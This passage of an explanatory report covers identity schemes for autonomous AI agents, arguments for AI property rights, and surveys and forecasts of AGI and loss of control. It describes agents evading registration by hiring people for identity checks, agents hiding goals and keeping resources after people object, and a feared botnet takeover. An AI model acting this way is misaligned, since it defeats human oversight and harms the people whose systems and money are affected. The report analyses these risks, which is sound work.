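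He expects this to make honest work more attractive, since a registered agent would have something to lose. But his wage forecast weakens this argument. If competition leaves an honest agent with a surplus of 50 cents a day, and fraud would bring in $70 a day after costs, losing legal customers is a small penalty. Registration would deter the agent far more if it needed an identifier to rent a server, because exclusion would then threaten its survival. The identifier would work best as a condition for buying computing power, which is also where Ball thinks anonymity should end.

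One version of the proposal would identify agents by the model they run on. If enough agents running on one model committed crimes, the authorities could exclude every self-sovereign agent that used it. Ball thinks this would encourage AI systems that help build new models to align those models well. But it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and agents would have less reason to obey the law if other agents' crimes could get them excluded anyway.

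Xu proposes a system that needs no central registry. Agents would create their own identities on a blockchain and build reputations there, which they could stake as a kind of collateral. But an agent with a bad reputation might create a new identity, because doing so costs almost nothing. Reputation restrains an agent only if newcomers have to work for low pay for long enough that starting again is expensive.

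Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in their markets to have a human owner, but this creates opportunities for a different kind of evasion. Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard, dated 2035, under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir, and then considered how attackers could get around it. A thief could bribe officials to record a living owner as dead, and an heir might profit from a real death. An agent could also hire people to pass identity checks for it and register an invented human as its owner. Each defence they added relied on another institution that attackers could deceive. These attacks are imaginary, but people already use false names and hired directors to hide who owns companies.

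Nobody has yet built the identity system Ball wants, and he doubts the American government could build it alone. He thinks the public would distrust a federal scheme, so a private company or charity might have to run it in partnership with the government.

### Rights to own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should allow sufficiently capable AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. Their main reason is human safety, so the argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

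They begin with people and an AI system that have conflicting goals. People can switch the system off or change its goal, and the system might be able to harm people first. So each side may do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one side's payoffs in a simple example, and the other side's are the same.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
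|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the peace, with trade | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (3 rather than 2) or attacks (1 rather than 0). If peace allows trade worth 2 to each side, keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent yields 4, while attacking yields only 3. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights make such trade possible, since an AI system has little reason to work for payment that anybody could take away. Repeated trade strengthens the reason to keep the peace, because a side that attacks today also loses the gains from all later deals.

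Rights don't guarantee peace even in this example. A side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, so peace requires each side to have some reason to trust the other. The payoffs could also change if a system became far more capable. It might then expect to gain 10 from an attack instead of 3, and trade worth 2 would no longer deter it. Bostrom's pi-calculating system would cooperate only until it became that capable.

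People could also lose a lot if the proposal worked. AI systems that could own property might save nearly everything they earned and eventually own half of all computing power, as in the earlier calculation. Taxes or limits on what they could own would slow this, but would also make peaceful trade less valuable to the systems, and that value is supposed to keep them peaceful.

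## Surveys and forecasts of when the transition would come

How soon anyone needs laws for AI systems that own property depends partly on when such systems might exist. Many people have forecast when AI will match human abilities, and some have estimated the chance that people will lose control of it. But none of the surveys discussed here included a question about whether a system with a non-human goal would be a different kind of economic participant. The closest questions were about wrongly set goals, loss of control and human extinction.

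### Opinions on wrong goals and loss of control

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016. Its respondents had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that 46% of them had substantial or extreme concern about a very powerful AI with wrongly set goals over the next thirty years, and 83% were that concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information. A "wrongly set" goal could be one that a person specified badly, so the question isn't quite about non-human goals. Respondents could also have been worried about something they thought was unlikely.

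AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The question doesn't specify how this would happen, so it covers both a dictator using obedient AI systems to rule the world forever and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

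The invitations went to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, long before the incidents of summer 2026.

Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had come to a Harvard talk on AI and extinction, but added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded. The median answer was about 50%, though people who go to such a talk are probably more worried than most. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

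In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took cost-effective precautions. But the survey counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with far stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

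In October 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it.

Someone could answer "very likely" to YouGov and still reject the claim that AI systems will have goals of their own. They might accept the explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that AI programs follow human goals but may make dangerous or illegal decisions along the way. That describes case (b), in which the bakery's agent breaks rules to buy butter.

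Concern seems to have grown since the summer of 2026. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The AI Impacts and Cybernews samples differ too much to measure the change. Most of Cybernews's respondents saw the greatest risks in how people use AI and how its spread affects society.

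### Capability forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts of AGI use very different definitions. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints the 2016 survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so such machines would count even if nobody used them.

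The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. It counts a system as AGI only if the system is on the market, costs no more than five times as much as a person, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

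Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines general AI by lists of tests. Its "weakly general" system only has to pass tests on a computer, while its "general" system must also do physical work such as assembling a model car. The threshold in *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is only that AI be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecaster and date | What must exist | Median date |
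|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines able to do every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI on sale, by the panel's own judgment | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
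| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecasts are a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.

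The panellists were also predicting one another's opinions, which differs slightly from predicting what machines can do. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error that critics had found in how its *Introducing LEAP* presented an earlier question of this sort.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In the scenario, AI takes over its company's programming in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to superintelligence would become 48, moving the date to spring 2029.

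In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think AI companies will probably build systems smarter than people within one to ten years. They put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%.

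Qubit also describes an informal poll of about a hundred people by Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. About 40% of the respondents worked at leading AI companies. Respondents typically expected that the first company to automate its AI research would be about three months ahead of its rivals and would give up only about one of those months for safety. If they are right, there would be very little time to intervene under the single-system account.

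### Why the dates are so far apart

Definitions explain part of the spread, but AI Impacts' two dates show that wording matters even when the definitions nearly match. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers who ran the latest survey say the reason is unclear. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a particular nurse or judge, while people asked about tasks picture a better computer.

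The dates also depend on which forecasters are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company employees have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work somewhere that expects rapid progress.

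Company leaders give even earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

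Older survey answers may also be out of date. AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed.

### What METR's task lengths add

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a check on short-term forecasts. It reports the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% and 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 50% reliability, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer show how far the newest models have advanced.

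At 80% reliability, the time horizons are much shorter. In April 2026, when the longest was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which was already close to the experts' forecast for December.

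The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability, while superforecasters gave 2028. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight, about 1.4 doublings, in about ten months. Either the experts expect a marked slowdown or they haven't fully accounted for the trend.

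Even a very long time horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't show that a system had met the panel's definition of AGI. The tasks are mostly software tasks whose results a program can check, while many occupations involve negotiation, office politics or waiting months to find out whether a decision was right.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think the transition has already come. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and claimed that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that test whether a player can work out the rules. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 99.9% that month, but only with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives the fairest comparison between models.

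ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The newspaper Expansión reported in September that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that AGI had arrived. The two scores came from the same model on the same day, so it is hard to treat either as a measure of the model alone. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that Astra could outperform a very good accountant, lawyer and engineer at their own jobs, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires.

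In the Cybernews survey a month later, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This definition is loose enough that reasonable people can disagree about whether a given system meets it.

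Nobody has shown that Astra has non-human goals, so anyone who thinks it is AGI should conclude that AGI need not have such goals. Astra provides little evidence on the question for people who think it isn't AGI.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

Other forecasts concern what agents might do, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" those from cyberattacks and biology. By September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

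Amodei based this forecast on the attack on Hugging Face. He imagined more capable agents with similar misaligned behaviour, so the forecast depends on two assumptions: that hacking skills will keep improving quickly, and that developers will fail to correct the behaviour. The first looks reasonable given recent progress. The second is less certain because, in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the controls from its commercial products made such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

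IBTimes UK reports that cybersecurity experts have questioned whether Amodei's botnet scenario is realistic. The internet consists of many separate networks running different software, and a botnet that size would need enormous resources. It would also have to take over machines faster than their owners cleaned them. But the article also says that an attacker could disrupt banks, airlines and businesses by disabling a few widely used providers. A much smaller attack could therefore do much of the damage Amodei fears.

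His forecast ends in September 2027, but it will be hard to judge even then, because he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, and an uneventful year wouldn't disprove that. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about predictions of extinction, arguing that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. In the same article, the computer scientist Eric Xing stresses how hard it is to make a working virus in a laboratory, though that objection is weaker against a botnet, which needs no laboratory.

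In 2019, Christiano expected control to fade slowly. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The dangers he and Amodei warn about could arise without agents that have new goals, since a botnet built to pass a test would be just as destructive.

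### What else would have to happen

A date for AGI is only a date for capability. For non-human goals to change the economy, several other things would have to happen:

1. People give capable systems money, accounts and time to work without supervision.
2. Some of those systems have a lasting goal that nobody set or endorsed.
3. Developers and owners fail to notice the goal, or fail to correct it.
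4. The systems obtain resources and keep them after people object.
5. They become numerous or rich enough to affect prices, or they damage something many people rely on.

AI could take years to spread through knowledge work after it becomes able to do most of it. Astral Codex Ten forecasts the gap between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The post gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI could spread faster, especially if it helps firms adopt it, but regulation could slow it down.

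Large economic effects could also arrive before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Most of them apparently expect changes this large from systems that fall short of AGI, and the question did not require those systems to have their own goals.

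Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of the whole sequence only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each of the five steps has a 90% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives about 3%. The chance of all five is actually about 30%, because in a careless world all five would probably happen.

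The steps may well be linked. A system clever enough to hide its goal would probably also be good at earning money, and competition that led firms to skip supervision might lead them to skip testing too. An early failure could instead make the later steps less likely by frightening governments into strict controls, in which case multiplying the probabilities would give too high an answer.

Adding up separate risks causes a similar problem. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If every chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If all 18 depended on the same underlying failure, the chance could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.
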